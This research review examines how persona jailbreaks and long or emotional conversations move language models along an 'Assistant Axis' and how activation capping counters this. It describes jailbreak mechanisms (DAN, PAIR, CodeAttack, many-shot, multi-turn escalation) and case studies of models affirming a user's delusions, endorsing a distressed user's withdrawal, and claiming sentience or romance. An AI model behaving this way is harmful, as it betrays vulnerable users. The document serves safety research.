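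In a similar experiment, Yoo and colleagues translated a persona attack into nine languages and combined it with 315 harmful requests in each. Without steering, Qwen 3 32B gave clear and useful help with 51.1% of the requests. Steering towards the Assistant lowered this to 22.9%, and steering away raised it to 57.7%. An axis extracted in the request's language increased harm by only 2.1 percentage points more than the English axis did, even though the two can point in quite different directions. A steering vector evidently doesn't need to be very accurate to work, so successful steering is weak evidence of the exact direction in which an attack moves the model.

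### Where persona prompts move the activations

Steering along the Assistant Axis can affect whether an attack succeeds, but an attack might still work by another route. Lu and colleagues therefore measured where role prompts move the model on the axis. They gave Qwen 3 32B and the other models one of the 275 roles with an unrelated question in the first turn, then one of 440 harmful questions in the second. The first answer's projection on the axis correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers in the second turn.

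A correlation of that size accounts for between 15% and 27% of the variation in harm. Models whose first answer was near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers afterwards, while those whose first answer was far from it sometimes did, depending on the role. Distance from the Assistant is better understood as making harm possible than as predicting how much harm to expect.

Persona vectors are more specific because each corresponds to a single trait. Chen and colleagues used them to track and steer traits such as sycophancy, and to detect character changes from fine-tuning. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) applies an evil persona vector to a model fine-tuned towards an evil character. The model's activations lay much farther along this vector when it answered successful attacks with a matching persona than when it answered direct harmful requests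 that failed.

This comparison changes both the persona in the prompt and whether the model complied. Activations recorded while a model writes something cruel may lie on the evil side regardless of why it wrote it. A better control would be successful attacks that assign no persona. Lu and colleagues also took their projections from the answers, so these reflect what the model has already written.

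A trait vector also captures only the behaviors present in the answers used to build it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found emotional validation in few of the answers that produced their sycophancy vector. Such a vector might barely detect the problem with the companion that Lu and colleagues recorded, whose main fault was validating everything the user felt.

Measuring activations before the model starts to answer avoids reading the answer itself. Cao (2026), in *Making Your LLMs More Objective*, did this at the last token of the prompt in three small models, using system prompts that assigned adversarial roles, harmless roles or personality traits. Cao first found the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests when the prompt assigns no role, then measured how far each assignment moved the harmful requests along it. Most assignments moved these requests towards the harmless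 side, and in each model four directions captured 77% to 79% of the variation among the shifts.

The assignments also changed whether Llama-3.2-3B refused or complied, in 12.4% of cases with harmful requests and 11.4% of cases with harmless ones. Even ordinary roles and personality traits had an effect, and some made the model refuse harmless requests. Persona attacks may therefore exploit a sensitivity to any assigned character.

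The size of the shift seems to depend on how strongly the prompt describes the character. *Neural Transparency* (2025) reports a linear relationship between persona scores and the strength of a trait in the system prompt, graded from 1 to 5. The test used only five prompts per grade, which another language model wrote to match that grade. It shows that the scores track the wording of the prompt, but not that they predict what the model will do.

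### Recognising harm and refusing it

A model can fail to refuse a harmful request because it no longer recognizes the harm, or because it recognizes the harm and helps anyway. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) finds separate internal signals for harmfulness and refusal, and reports that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal without reversing the model's judgement of harm. If a persona attack replaces the Assistant with a villain, we would expect this pattern, since a villain can know that a request is harmful and not care.

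Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, tested role-play attacks on three model families. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, then compared the average activations for the harmful and harmless requests. At the request, the difference remained strong even when the role-play had overturned a refusal. At the tokens that introduce the model's answer, the difference had shrunk and turned away from its usual direction. It was weaker there when the model gave in than when it still refused.

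When they added the missing part of the difference back at the start of the answer, the models refused again, so its loss helps to cause the jailbreak. The Assistant Axis, by contrast, mostly made models give harmless answers and seldom made them refuse. The persona and the decision to refuse may be two separate points at which the same attack can fail.

Chowdhury and colleagues also split each attack into a persona, a scenario and a set of instructions, and found that a part with little effect alone could have a large effect when combined with the others. This can happen even in a formula where pieces of evidence simply add up. A part that adds 2 to the log-odds of compliance raises the probability from 0.2% to 1.8% when the log-odds start at −6, but from 27% to 73% when they start at −1. To find out whether the parts interact, researchers would have to compare their effects in log-odds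 instead of percentages.

Cao's result is also ambiguous because Cao recorded activations at the last token of the prompt, where Chowdhury and colleagues saw the difference shrink although it was intact at the request. A shift towards the harmless side at that token might mean that the model is less inclined to refuse, not necessarily that it finds the request harmless.

*HARC* (2026) finds a different pattern in each of three attacks. DAN is a well-known persona attack, PAIR automatically rewords the request, and CodeAttack disguises it as programming.

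| Attack | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | intact | suppressed | strong |
| PAIR | reversed | active | strong |
| CodeAttack | suppressed | suppressed | moderate |

DAN's row for the prompt agrees with the role-play results. The last column is harder for the persona account to explain, because a character who is willing to help should not produce a strong refusal signal while doing so. *HARC* explains it as a signal that arrives too late to redirect an answer already under way. Alternatively, the Assistant may still be partly present behind the role, which would fit Berczi and colleagues' concession that models with an induced persona are largely role-playing.

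### Examples, escalation and requests that look harmless

In many-shot attacks, the model's internal state moves further as the number of examples grows. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) tracks the activations at the last token of the prompt in a two-dimensional projection fitted to harmful and harmless requests. With more examples, harmful requests move steadily from the harmful side to the harmless side. The averages for 2, 4 and 8 examples lie in order along this path, and by 16 examples the requests form a separate group on the harmless side. The paper describes this as vector addition, with each example adding a small, consistent shift.

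That description fits the idea of accumulating evidence, but we can't tell from the order of the points how quickly the pushes weaken. If every example counted equally, eight would cover half of the distance that 16 cover. If the evidence grew with the square root of the number of examples, as in the invented case with α = 0.5, eight would cover 71% of it. Measuring these distances along a persona vector would test the discount in the belief dynamics model without using the language model's answers. The direction in this experiment separates harmful from harmless requests, so movement along it doesn't show whether the examples also change the character.

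Some attacks appear to work mainly by changing how harmful the material seems to the model. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, found that an 8-billion-parameter model tended to represent its own harmful answers as harmless at the end of a multi-turn attack. This tendency grew as more of the conversation was included in its context. Zhou, Zare Zade and Zhu (2026), in *Alignment of LRMs via Counter-Aligned Few-Shot Conversation Exposure*, found that a few examples of bad behaviour shifted reasoning models' representations of harmful and harmless requests in the same direction, until the two were hard to tell apart. A model that loses this distinction might treat harmful requests as harmless, but it might equally treat both kinds with suspicion.

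### Which attacks the persona account covers

The persona account is strongest for prompts that openly assign a role. These attacks succeed far more often than the same questions asked directly, and steering the model towards the Assistant reduces their success. Under these prompts, the model still represents the request as harmful but becomes less likely to refuse it. The account is incomplete even here, because Qwen still helped with more than a fifth of the requests when steered along the axis.

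Attacks that disguise a request, or build up to it gradually, need a different explanation, because the Assistant could comply with them without any change of character if it misunderstood what it was helping with. The gibberish strings that Marks and colleagues treat as bugs also fall outside the persona account. Many-shot attacks fit it only partly. Varied examples generalise across topics in a way that suggests a new character, but the measured movement is along a direction related to harm.

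These divisions are provisional. The experiments on disguise and escalation measured harm or refusal but not the Assistant Axis, so those attacks may also have changed the persona. Attacks that look different can also share a component. Ball and colleagues found that a vector from one class of jailbreak stopped several others. Measuring both the projection on the axis and the harm signal during the same attacks would show whether each attack changes the persona, the harm signal, or both.

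The same measurement would be useful for drift. The companion missed a possible allusion to suicide. Another character may have been speaking, or the Assistant may have been otherwise unchanged but, after a long and gentle conversation, no longer recognized the message as a sign of danger.

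## Do long or emotional conversations move the model in the same way?

Lu and colleagues tracked the Assistant Axis through long conversations that did not begin with an instruction to play a role. They wrote 20 simulated users, five for each of four kinds of conversation: coding help, writing help, therapy-like conversation, and philosophical discussion about AI. One user is a perfectionist graduate student who writes to the model late at night, when no therapist is available. Kimi K2 generated 20 topics for each user, which made 100 conversations of each kind, with up to 15 turns each. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 played the users in separate runs, so that the result would not depend on one model's habits. The models under test had no system prompt.

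At each turn, the researchers averaged the activations over the reply tokens and over all conversations that had reached that turn, then projected the average onto the axis. The models moved slightly in coding and writing conversations but stayed in the Assistant's usual range. In therapy and philosophy conversations, they ended much farther from the Assistant. This happened in all three models and with all three simulated users. Llama moved farthest in philosophy conversations and was steadiest in writing. Gemma also drifted somewhat during writing, probably because some users asked for particular creative voices.

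Persona attacks and conversations without an attack can therefore both lower the same measurement, but the simulated users in these conversations had instructions to evoke interesting persona behaviour in the other model and to keep the conversation going where a person might have stopped. People checked that the transcripts read naturally, but Lu and colleagues still list the synthetic users as a limitation and recommend repeating the experiment with humans. The instructions were the same for all four kinds of conversation, so they don't easily explain why coding and therapy had such different results.

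Emotion alone doesn't seem to explain the drift either. Coding and writing conversations mostly stayed near the Assistant, although one coding topic involves a student who is anxious because a partner is counting on them, and one writing topic involves an editor whose mind is racing before a deadline. What the user wants from the model may matter more than their emotions.

To find out which messages came before the movement, the researchers grouped the user messages by meaning and compared the replies that followed. Replies stayed near the Assistant after requests for bounded tasks, technical explanations, edits and practical instructions. They were farthest from it after messages that pressed the model to reflect on its own processes, demanded an account of what its experience is like, asked for creative writing in a specific voice, or disclosed emotional vulnerability.

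Most of these messages ask for a different way of speaking. A user who complains that the model is hiding behind its training, and wants something rawer, is asking for another character without naming one. This is a weak version of the instruction that opened the insider-trading conversation. Emotional disclosures contain no such request, so they are the best test of whether drift can happen without an implicit instruction. But the averages are by type of conversation and don't separate these disclosures from other messages.

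### Conversations that went wrong

For their case studies, Lu and colleagues had a person or a language model imitate users who might draw worrying replies. In one conversation with Qwen, a user came to believe they were developing a new theory of AI sentience. Qwen hedged at first, but the projection fell as the user kept objecting that there was more to it than pattern matching. When the user mentioned that relatives were worried, Qwen denied that the user was losing touch with reality and praised them as a pioneer. The projection stayed low for the rest of the conversation.

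The isolated user who confided a traumatic experience also talked to Qwen, and the projection fell slowly during that conversation. A third user, in emotional distress, became attached to Llama. Llama's replies were cautious at first, but it later claimed a special relationship with the user. When the user stopped wanting to talk to other people and spoke of leaving the world behind, Llama endorsed the idea without treating it as an emergency.

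These examples show that such failures can happen, but not how often, because the researchers were looking for them. *DelusionEval* (2026) instead uses transcripts of real conversations from people who reported psychological harm, such as delusional thinking, related to their chatbot use. It replays each transcript up to a user's message, has the model under test write the next reply, and scores that reply with another language model. It then returns to the original transcript for the next turn, so the tested model's replies never influence what comes later. This avoids simulated users, but it also removes any feedback from the model's own drift. Recording the projection on the Assistant Axis during such replays would show whether real conversations produce the same movement as simulated ones.

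### Does a drifted model do more harm?

The correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 between a model's position on the axis and its harmful answers came entirely from positions produced by role prompts, not from drifting conversations. Lu and colleagues followed each of 2,750 opening turns with the 440 harmful questions, for about 1.2 million combinations.

In this experiment, a model far from the Assistant has just received an instruction to be, for example, a demon. That instruction is still in the prompt when the harmful question arrives, so it could lower the projection and separately cause the harmful answer. The character also matters, since the angel was less harmful than the demon at a similar distance.

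A drifted companion might be more like the angel. It could refuse to help with ransomware but still encourage someone to stop seeing their friends, and a test made up of criminal requests would miss that harm. Researchers could ask the same 440 questions at turn 15 of the therapy conversations and score the ordinary replies separately for bad advice. Without that test, we can't infer much from the correlation about the harm that drift causes.

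### Activation capping

A correlation also can't show that position on the axis causes anything. To test this, Lu and colleagues stopped the projection from falling below a set level, a method they call activation capping. At each token, they replace the activation h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h on it, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. If the projection is above τ, the minimum is zero and h does not change. If the projection is 2 and τ is 5, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v and the projection rises to exactly 5. This assumes v has length one, since a longer v would overshoot. The part of h at right angles to v does not change.

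Ordinary steering pushes every activation by the same amount, whereas capping pushes only those whose projection is below τ. The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of the projections in their role-play data, which they say is about where the Assistant's average answer lies. If so, capping also pushes activations in many of the Assistant's own answers, although Anthropic calls it a light-touch method that intervenes only when activations leave the normal range. Benchmark scores are better evidence that capping is gentle.

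Capping one layer had little useful effect. The best settings capped eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the middle to late part of each network. With these settings, harmful answers to the 1,100 persona attacks fell by nearly 60%, though Anthropic gives roughly 50% in its summary. Scores held up on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and a few improved slightly.

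The researchers chose these settings from many combinations of layers and thresholds, using the same attacks and benchmarks on which they report the result, so the reduction on new attacks would probably be somewhat smaller. A 60% cut also leaves a good deal of harm, because attacks that succeeded 80% of the time would still succeed 32% of the time. Even so, this is a causal test. Restoring the projection changed the outcome of many attacks, so the position on the axis matters for those attacks.

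There is much less evidence for drift. Lu and colleagues replayed the case studies with the same user messages while capping the activations. Qwen now hedged about AI sentience and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. It also supported the isolated user while suggesting contact with other people. Llama recognised signs of serious distress. Capping had a similar effect on the insider-trading attack, where Qwen still accepted the role but offered ethical alternatives or refused.

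The harm from attacks is reported as a rate, while the harm from drift is shown only through a few examples, because an attack ends in an answer that a grader can mark as harmful or not. The harm from drift is spread over many turns, and there is no agreed way to count it. The researchers say that the right response to a vulnerable user is beyond the scope of their paper, and they don't claim that the capped replies are the best ones. The replays are also artificial, because a user whose companion had suggested calling a friend might have written something quite different next. The researchers found that keeping the old messages did not dramatically disrupt the conversations, but capping was still tested only on messages written for another model's replies.

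Researchers could run a larger test fairly simply by repeating the therapy and philosophy conversations with and without capping, letting the simulated users respond freely, and having graders judge whole transcripts without knowing which were capped.

The replays do provide one piece of evidence for a shared mechanism, because the cap that the researchers chose to stop attacks also helped in conversations without an attack. A proper transfer experiment would need many more conversations and a comparison with the same cap on a random direction. A single remedy can also work on two problems with different causes. If the Assistant end of the axis encodes sober, professional behaviour, pushing a model towards it would improve almost any conversation that had gone wrong, whatever the cause.

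### One projection, two directions

A shared fall along the axis doesn't mean that the activations moved the same way. Suppose activation space had only three dimensions, with the Assistant Axis as the first coordinate. An attack moves the activation by (−3, 0.5, 0), and an emotional conversation moves it by (−3, 0, 4). Both have lost exactly 3 along the axis, so a plot of the projection would show the same drop. The cosine of the angle between the two movements is

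cos = [(−3)·(−3) + 0.5·0 + 0·4] / (√9.25 · √25) = 9 / 15.2 ≈ 0.59

which is an angle of about 54 degrees. The attack moved the activation almost entirely along the axis, while the conversation moved it mostly in another direction. If capping restored the first coordinate, it would undo nearly all of the attack's effect, leaving (0, 0.5, 0). It would leave (0, 0, 4) of the conversation's effect, which is 80% of the original distance. What remained of the two movements would have nothing in common.

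Let f₁ and f₂ be the shares of each movement's squared length that lie along the axis. If the remaining parts are unrelated to each other, the cosine between the movements is √(f₁·f₂). In the example, the shares are 97% and 36%. With real activations, which have thousands of dimensions, they could be much smaller. All the role directions together explained at most about a third of the variation among replies in real chats. That is a different quantity, but it suggests that activations can vary a lot off the axis. If a fifth of each movement's squared length lay along the axis, two movements with identical falls in projection could have a cosine of 0.2.

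No published work appears to have measured the angle between the directions in which persona attacks and natural drift move a model. The existing measurements mostly use different scales. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* tracks attacks in a plane that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* tracks them along an evil persona vector, while the drift trajectories are projections onto the Assistant Axis.

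Measuring the angle between drift and an attack directly would be easy to get wrong, since insider trading and trauma are different subjects and would produce different activations even if the same Assistant discussed both. Researchers could instead write two replies to the same message in a drifted conversation, one from the drifted model and one in the Assistant's usual manner. Running the same model over both texts and subtracting the activations should remove much of the subject matter. They could do the same for an attack and compare the two differences. A cosine near 1 would be strong evidence that drift and the attack share a direction. A cosine that stayed near zero over many pairs would mean that they have little in common beyond not being the Assistant.

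*Many Are My Names* (2026) has a useful control for this kind of experiment. It uses sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into separate features, and pushes the model along one feature at a time to see how far it moves along the axis between the Assistant and other personas. A push can move the model along that axis merely because it points partly the same way. The paper therefore measures how far random features with the same cosine with the axis move the model, and counts only the excess. Drift needs a similar baseline, which could be how far an arbitrary change of topic moves the model along the Assistant Axis.

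A model's behaviour can also change in important ways that hardly involve the axis. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) extracts an Assistant Axis in five model families, including Qwen3.5, GPT-OSS and Gemma-4, and compares it with a direction for deferring to authoritative sources. The two directions were nearly orthogonal, with cosines between −0.04 and 0.06. In the four cases reported, removing the Assistant direction changed the rate at which models followed a source by only 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. A conversation that made a model more deferential in this way could therefore leave its projection on the axis almost unchanged.

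### Does the axis mean the same thing at turn 15?

The Assistant Axis is computed from single answers to a role prompt and a question, but the drift experiment applies it to replies much later in a conversation. This works only if the direction still means the same thing in those later replies. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that some directions change meaning during a conversation (*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*).

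They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B. They asked yes-or-no questions with known answers and trained a classifier to tell from the activations at the answer whether it was true. With nothing else in the prompt, the classifier separated true and false answers cleanly. Then they told the model that it was opposite day and it should answer every question falsely. After a few examples, the classifier marked the false answers as true. A direction for ethical answers reversed in the same way.

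The classifier may have learned which answer the model was supposed to give rather than which was true, so the researchers retrained it with opposite-day examples included and tested it on two long conversations. One, from earlier research, was about the model's consciousness. In the other, the model talked about the power of chakras and ended by calling itself a god. The direction still worked for basic science, but it reversed for questions about the conversation's subject. The model's accuracy fell from 86% to 36% on questions about its own consciousness and from 78% to 0% on chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

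Scripts written by other models had effects similar to those of a conversation that Gemma took part in. When the script had two copies of a model argue for and against their own consciousness, the representation switched back and forth with the speaker. Science-fiction stories on similar themes changed it much less. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model's representations reorganise to fit the role it is currently playing, and that this doesn't necessarily mean its beliefs have changed.

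The result seems to conflict with Sturgeon and colleagues' finding that facts about a historical character barely changed what a model represented as true. But those facts were about the character's life and didn't include the character's false beliefs, whereas in the chakras conversation the model had already made the strange claims itself. The two studies also used different probes and models. If the difference between the conversations explains the results, many turns in a role may change a model's representations more than a list of planted facts does.

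Lampinen and colleagues also found that steering along a direction could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation, though not at all points. They did not test the Assistant Axis, but if it behaved like that, capping would sometimes push a drifted model farther from the Assistant. In the replayed case studies, capping improved replies late in the conversations, which is some evidence against this. A smaller change would be harder to notice. The same projection might correspond to a different character after 15 turns about grief than at the start, and the curves for therapy and coding would then not be on quite the same scale.

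The direction of the axis appears to depend on context even without drift. Yoo and colleagues found that in Qwen 3 32B, the Chinese axis has a cosine similarity of only 0.62 with the English one, the lowest of any language with a lot of text on the web. They suggest that Qwen's Assistant persona in Chinese partly involves following rules, because the model declines or misanswers politically sensitive questions in Chinese. Researchers could test whether long conversations have a similar effect by placing one before the role prompts and extracting the axis again.

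Lampinen and colleagues used few conversations and few concepts, and they read the activations only after an answer was in the text. They therefore can't show that the reversed representations cause the changed answers, and asking the question may itself have shifted the model's role. Lu and colleagues say that their list of roles is probably incomplete and that part of the Assistant persona may be in the weights without showing up in the activations.

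### Whose emotion is it?

To respond well in a conversation about trauma, a model needs to represent the user's distress. Some of the movement in therapy conversations might therefore come from representing the user's feelings, not from taking on a new character. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) warns that a model can represent fear while attributing it to a user or a fictional character, so representing an emotion does not by itself mean the model is in that emotional state.

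Emotional language may lower the projection no matter whose emotion it expresses, because calm is a trait of the Assistant end and bitterness is a trait of the other. But steering base models towards the Assistant made them produce more therapist characters, so a reply in a therapist's professional manner should stay close to the Assistant even on a painful subject. Comparing professional and intimate replies to the same disclosure would separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the character.

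If emotion drives the movement, it might use parts of the network that an attack doesn't need. In English-only experiments, *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) traces the expression of six basic emotions to particular neurons and attention heads, and controls the emotion in the generated text by changing their activity. If disabling these components stopped drift in therapy conversations but had no effect on the insider-trading attack, that would be good evidence against shared components.

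Models can also drift into expressing distress of their own. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave models tasks such as number puzzles with no solution and rejected every answer, in *Gemma Needs Help*. A language model scored the frustration in the replies from 0 to 10. With Gemma 3 27B, the average rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, and more than 70% of the eight-turn conversations reached 5. The worst replies broke down into incoherent apologies. Gemini models expressed milder distress. For every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, fewer than 1% of conversations reached 5.

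The difference seems to come from post-training. Before it, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo had similar tendencies to continue in a distressed tone, but post-training increased this tendency in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. Soligo and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies to number puzzles, which cut the rate of highly frustrated replies from 35% to 0.3% across all their tests. An internal measure of emotion also fell, so the training seems to have done more than stop the model from expressing emotion.

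The repaired model still did badly when the researchers had it continue a reply that was already extremely distressed. 38% of its continuations scored 5 or more, and no model they tested recovered consistently. Similarly, safety training in Anil and colleagues' experiments with planted examples made a bad answer less likely at the start but barely changed how the model responded to further examples. The poor recovery also fits the idea that a model's own words count as evidence about who is speaking, although forcing a model to continue in the middle of an outburst is an extreme case.

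Emotional conversations therefore don't all have the same effect on a model. Qwen drifted towards acting as an intimate companion when a user confided in it, yet models in the Qwen family stayed calm when a user repeatedly rejected their work. Soligo and colleagues did not measure the Assistant Axis, so we don't know whether Gemma's distress lies along it or mostly off it.

The same gap exists for the strongest current models. Lu and colleagues tested three open models without reasoning, switching off Qwen's thinking mode, and say that none of the three was at the frontier. *Authority Bias in Language Models* extracted the axis from newer models, but no one seems to have published a replication of the drift trajectories on a reasoning or frontier model. The low distress scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 suggest that some kinds of drift are rarer in such models. But Geng and colleagues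 found that GPT-5 changed more than half of its stated positions after a debate, so resistance to one kind of pressure is weak evidence of resistance to others.

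## Does drift build up over a conversation, or follow the latest message?

If a model treats a conversation as accumulating evidence about who is speaking, its persona should depend on the whole prompt and recover slowly from drift. In the earlier invented example, each intimate message raised the log-odds of another persona by a net 0.2, and each exchange about a spreadsheet lowered them by 0.1, so undoing ten intimate turns would take twenty turns of spreadsheet work. If the model mainly responds to the latest message, it should leave the Assistant persona as soon as the user confides something and return as soon as the user asks for a formula.

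The truth could lie between the two. Let xₙ be the model's position on the Assistant Axis at turn n, and f(mₙ) the position that the latest message would produce at the start of a fresh conversation. A simple formula for partial memory is

xₙ = ρ·xₙ₋₁ + (1 − ρ)·f(mₙ)

Here ρ is the share of the previous position that carries over to the next turn. The influence of old messages fades in this formula, whereas log-odds add up permanently, but a ρ close to 1 also makes drift and recovery slow. In the table, the model starts at 0. The user sends ten intimate messages that would each produce −4 in a fresh conversation, then ten practical ones that would each produce 0.

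| Point in the conversation | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 intimate message | −4.0 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| After 10 intimate messages | −4.0 | −4.0 | −2.6 |
| After 1 practical message | 0.0 | −2.0 | −2.3 |
| After 10 practical messages | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.9 |

If ρ is small, a user can end the drift by changing the subject, but if it is close to 1, they may have to start a new conversation to end it quickly.

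### What the latest message predicts

Lu and colleagues tested this in simulated conversations about coding, writing, emotional problems and AI. For each of their three models, they used a small language model to turn about 15,000 user messages into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent each message's meaning. They then fitted a linear regression to predict the model's position on the Assistant Axis in its next reply from the message's embedding. The message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the position moved from the previous reply.

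They conclude that the model's position depends most strongly on the latest message, not on where the model was before. The message's content predicts the change in position poorly, which is a problem for the simplest version of the evidence account. In that version, each message adds a fixed amount of evidence that depends on its content, so the content should predict the change better than it predicts the position.

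However, a model that only adds up evidence could produce the same pattern. Suppose a user's messages become steadily more intimate and the model's position falls by about 0.2 every turn, with small random variations, reaching about −3 by turn 15. The intimacy of the latest message predicts the position almost perfectly, because both change steadily with the turn number. But it doesn't predict how far the position moves each turn, which is always about the same.

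Even in a model with no memory, a message could predict the model's position but not the change from its previous position. Suppose each conversation keeps to one subject, which fixes the model's average position. If these averages have a variance of 3 across conversations and each reply adds random noise with a variance of 1, a message that reveals the subject accounts for 75% of the variation in position. It accounts for none of the change between two replies on the same subject, because that change is only noise.

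In the partial-memory formula, subtracting xₙ₋₁ from both sides gives a change of (1 − ρ)·(f(mₙ) − xₙ₋₁), which depends on the previous position as well as the message. Lu and colleagues did not hold the previous position fixed in their regression, though they note that each user message depends on the conversation before it. For example, a user who complains that the model is still hedging is reacting to its earlier replies, so the message contains some of the history. Including the previous position in the regression would give an estimate of ρ, but a better method would be to put the same message at the end of different histories.

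### The same question after different histories

*ContextEcho* applies this method to 57 real sessions from 29 people who had worked with one of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. The researchers copied a session at a chosen point, told the model to set the coding task aside for a moment, and asked it one of 25 short questions, such as which programming language was its favourite. They then discarded the copy so the question could not affect the rest of the session. As a control, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure. A language model scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully like the Assistant), and drift is the score after filler minus the score after the real session.

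In the main comparison, 23 models received the same session of 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps, and were tested at 12 points along it. On the five questions about coding and the model itself, 17 of the models drifted by at least 0.30 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 drifted by 0.83 and Claude Opus 4.1 by −0.05, so the company that made a model was a poor guide to how much it drifted. In a later test, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly at all.

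The final question was the same in both conditions, so the difference must come from the history, and ρ in the formula is above zero for the models that drifted. Across all 57 sessions, the drift was already present at the first measurement and declined slightly afterwards, rather than building up. At the beginning of the main session, some models shifted almost immediately and others after tens of steps. Sessions with shuffled contents and sessions on unrelated topics had a similar effect. Most of the tests gave the model only a fixed window of text, which could hide growth, but complete histories produced the same pattern.

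The belief dynamics model can explain the fast start, because the first examples count most. It has more trouble explaining why the average scores then stayed well above zero, because each further example should make the other persona more likely until it is nearly certain. The results look more like a language model quickly recognising a kind of conversation and then adjusting its manner to suit it.

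Summarising the session did not reset the drift. Coding agents compact a long history by replacing it with a summary, and the corpus contained 169 such events. On average, the drift changed by −0.03 points from just before a summary to just after it, within the 0.08 points that the researchers had decided beforehand to treat as no change. If the drift depended on the amount of text, compaction should have reduced it, though a summary of coding work may be enough to suggest the same kind of conversation.

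The size of these effects is uncertain. In tests of Claude Sonnet 5, drift averaged 0.165 points over all sessions, and five judge models disagreed even about its direction. However, the judges consistently ranked some models as drifting more than others. Simple measures that don't require a judge, such as how often answers hedged or named a favourite, showed the same shift. Answers about preferences and relationships became more personal, but answers to questions like "Who are you?" hardly changed.

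### Why coding looked stable before

Lu and colleagues found that coding conversations kept their models near the Assistant persona, which seems to contradict *ContextEcho*. Conversation length explains only part of the difference. Lu and colleagues stopped at 15 turns, while the donated sessions in *ContextEcho* ran from 28 to 2,484 user turns. But many models in *ContextEcho* had already drifted at the first point measured.

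The two studies agree on Llama 3.3 70B, whose gap of −0.03 in *ContextEcho* is consistent with its stable projection in coding conversations. They conflict on Qwen 3 32B, which drifted in all 57 sessions.

The most likely explanation is that the two studies measured different things. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations while the model was answering coding requests. *ContextEcho* interrupted the coding to ask the model about itself. A model could answer every coding request as the Assistant while becoming more likely to name a favourite language if asked, and the projection during the coding replies might not show this change. *ContextEcho* also steered a model's activations along one axis, but this did not reproduce the behavioural scores.

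Another difference is that models in *ContextEcho* read a session written by another model, whereas Lu and colleagues' models read their own replies. In the same model, sessions from Claude Code caused roughly twice as much drift as sessions from Codex CLI, so the models may partly have been imitating Claude's more personal style. *ContextEcho* did not test whether its 23 models drift in the same way when they read their own replies.

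Researchers could settle this for Qwen by asking the *ContextEcho* questions after Lu and colleagues' coding conversations and recording the projection onto the Assistant Axis while the model answers. If the answers became more personal and the projection stayed high, the axis would not capture this kind of drift. If the projection fell only when the model answered these questions, the earlier coding replies would have hidden the effect of the conversation history.

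Attacks by persistent users also show the influence of history. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), simulated users kept pressing models that had refused harmful requests. The share of safe replies fell from nearly all to about 45% at a depth of 11, even though an automatic classifier rated more and more of the users' messages as safe. A model that responded only to the latest message should have recovered as the messages became milder. But the paper notes that a mild follow-up question can refer back to the harmful goal. The model then needs the history to understand the request, which is different from a gradual change of persona.

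### Companions and real users

Companion chatbots are designed for long emotional conversations, so any build-up should be easy to see in them. *CompanionSafe* (2026) tests language models at four conversation lengths in 1,300 simulated settings, each combining a user, a companion character suited to that user and a scenario. Both closed and open-source models showed greater safety risks in longer conversations.

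The rise in unsafe dialogues with length looks like drift, but longer dialogues also give a model more chances to fail. Suppose a dialogue counts as unsafe if any reply in it is unsafe, and each reply has an independent 5% chance of being unsafe. Then 5% of one-turn dialogues would be unsafe, but about 30% of seven-turn dialogues. The rise could therefore occur even if the risk per reply were constant or falling. A better measure of drift would be the rate of unsafe replies at each turn among conversations that had been safe until then. The models were also playing an assigned companion, so an unsafe reply may come from the role itself rather than from drift away from it.

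*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best record of real conversations. It covers 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who, according to them or their families, were psychologically harmed by their chatbot use. The researchers wrote 28 codes for messages, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be sentient, and had a Gemini model apply them. On a sample of 560 messages, the model agreed with the majority of the researchers' own labels 77.9% of the time.

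In all but one of the logs, the chatbot claimed emotions or otherwise presented itself as sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. After a user treated the chatbot as a person, it was 2.3 times as likely to claim sentience.

These ratios suggest that the chatbot responds quickly to what the user has just written. They would also be high if some conversations were romantic throughout, because romantic messages from the user and the chatbot would occur close together even if neither prompted the other. Comparing messages within the same conversation would help separate the two explanations.

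After a message from either side expressing romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was also, on average, more than twice as long as after other messages. After a chatbot claimed to be sentient, it was more than 50% longer. Moore and colleagues say that such talk could encourage people to stay or result from their staying. The pattern does not show that the model's persona changes as a conversation gets longer.

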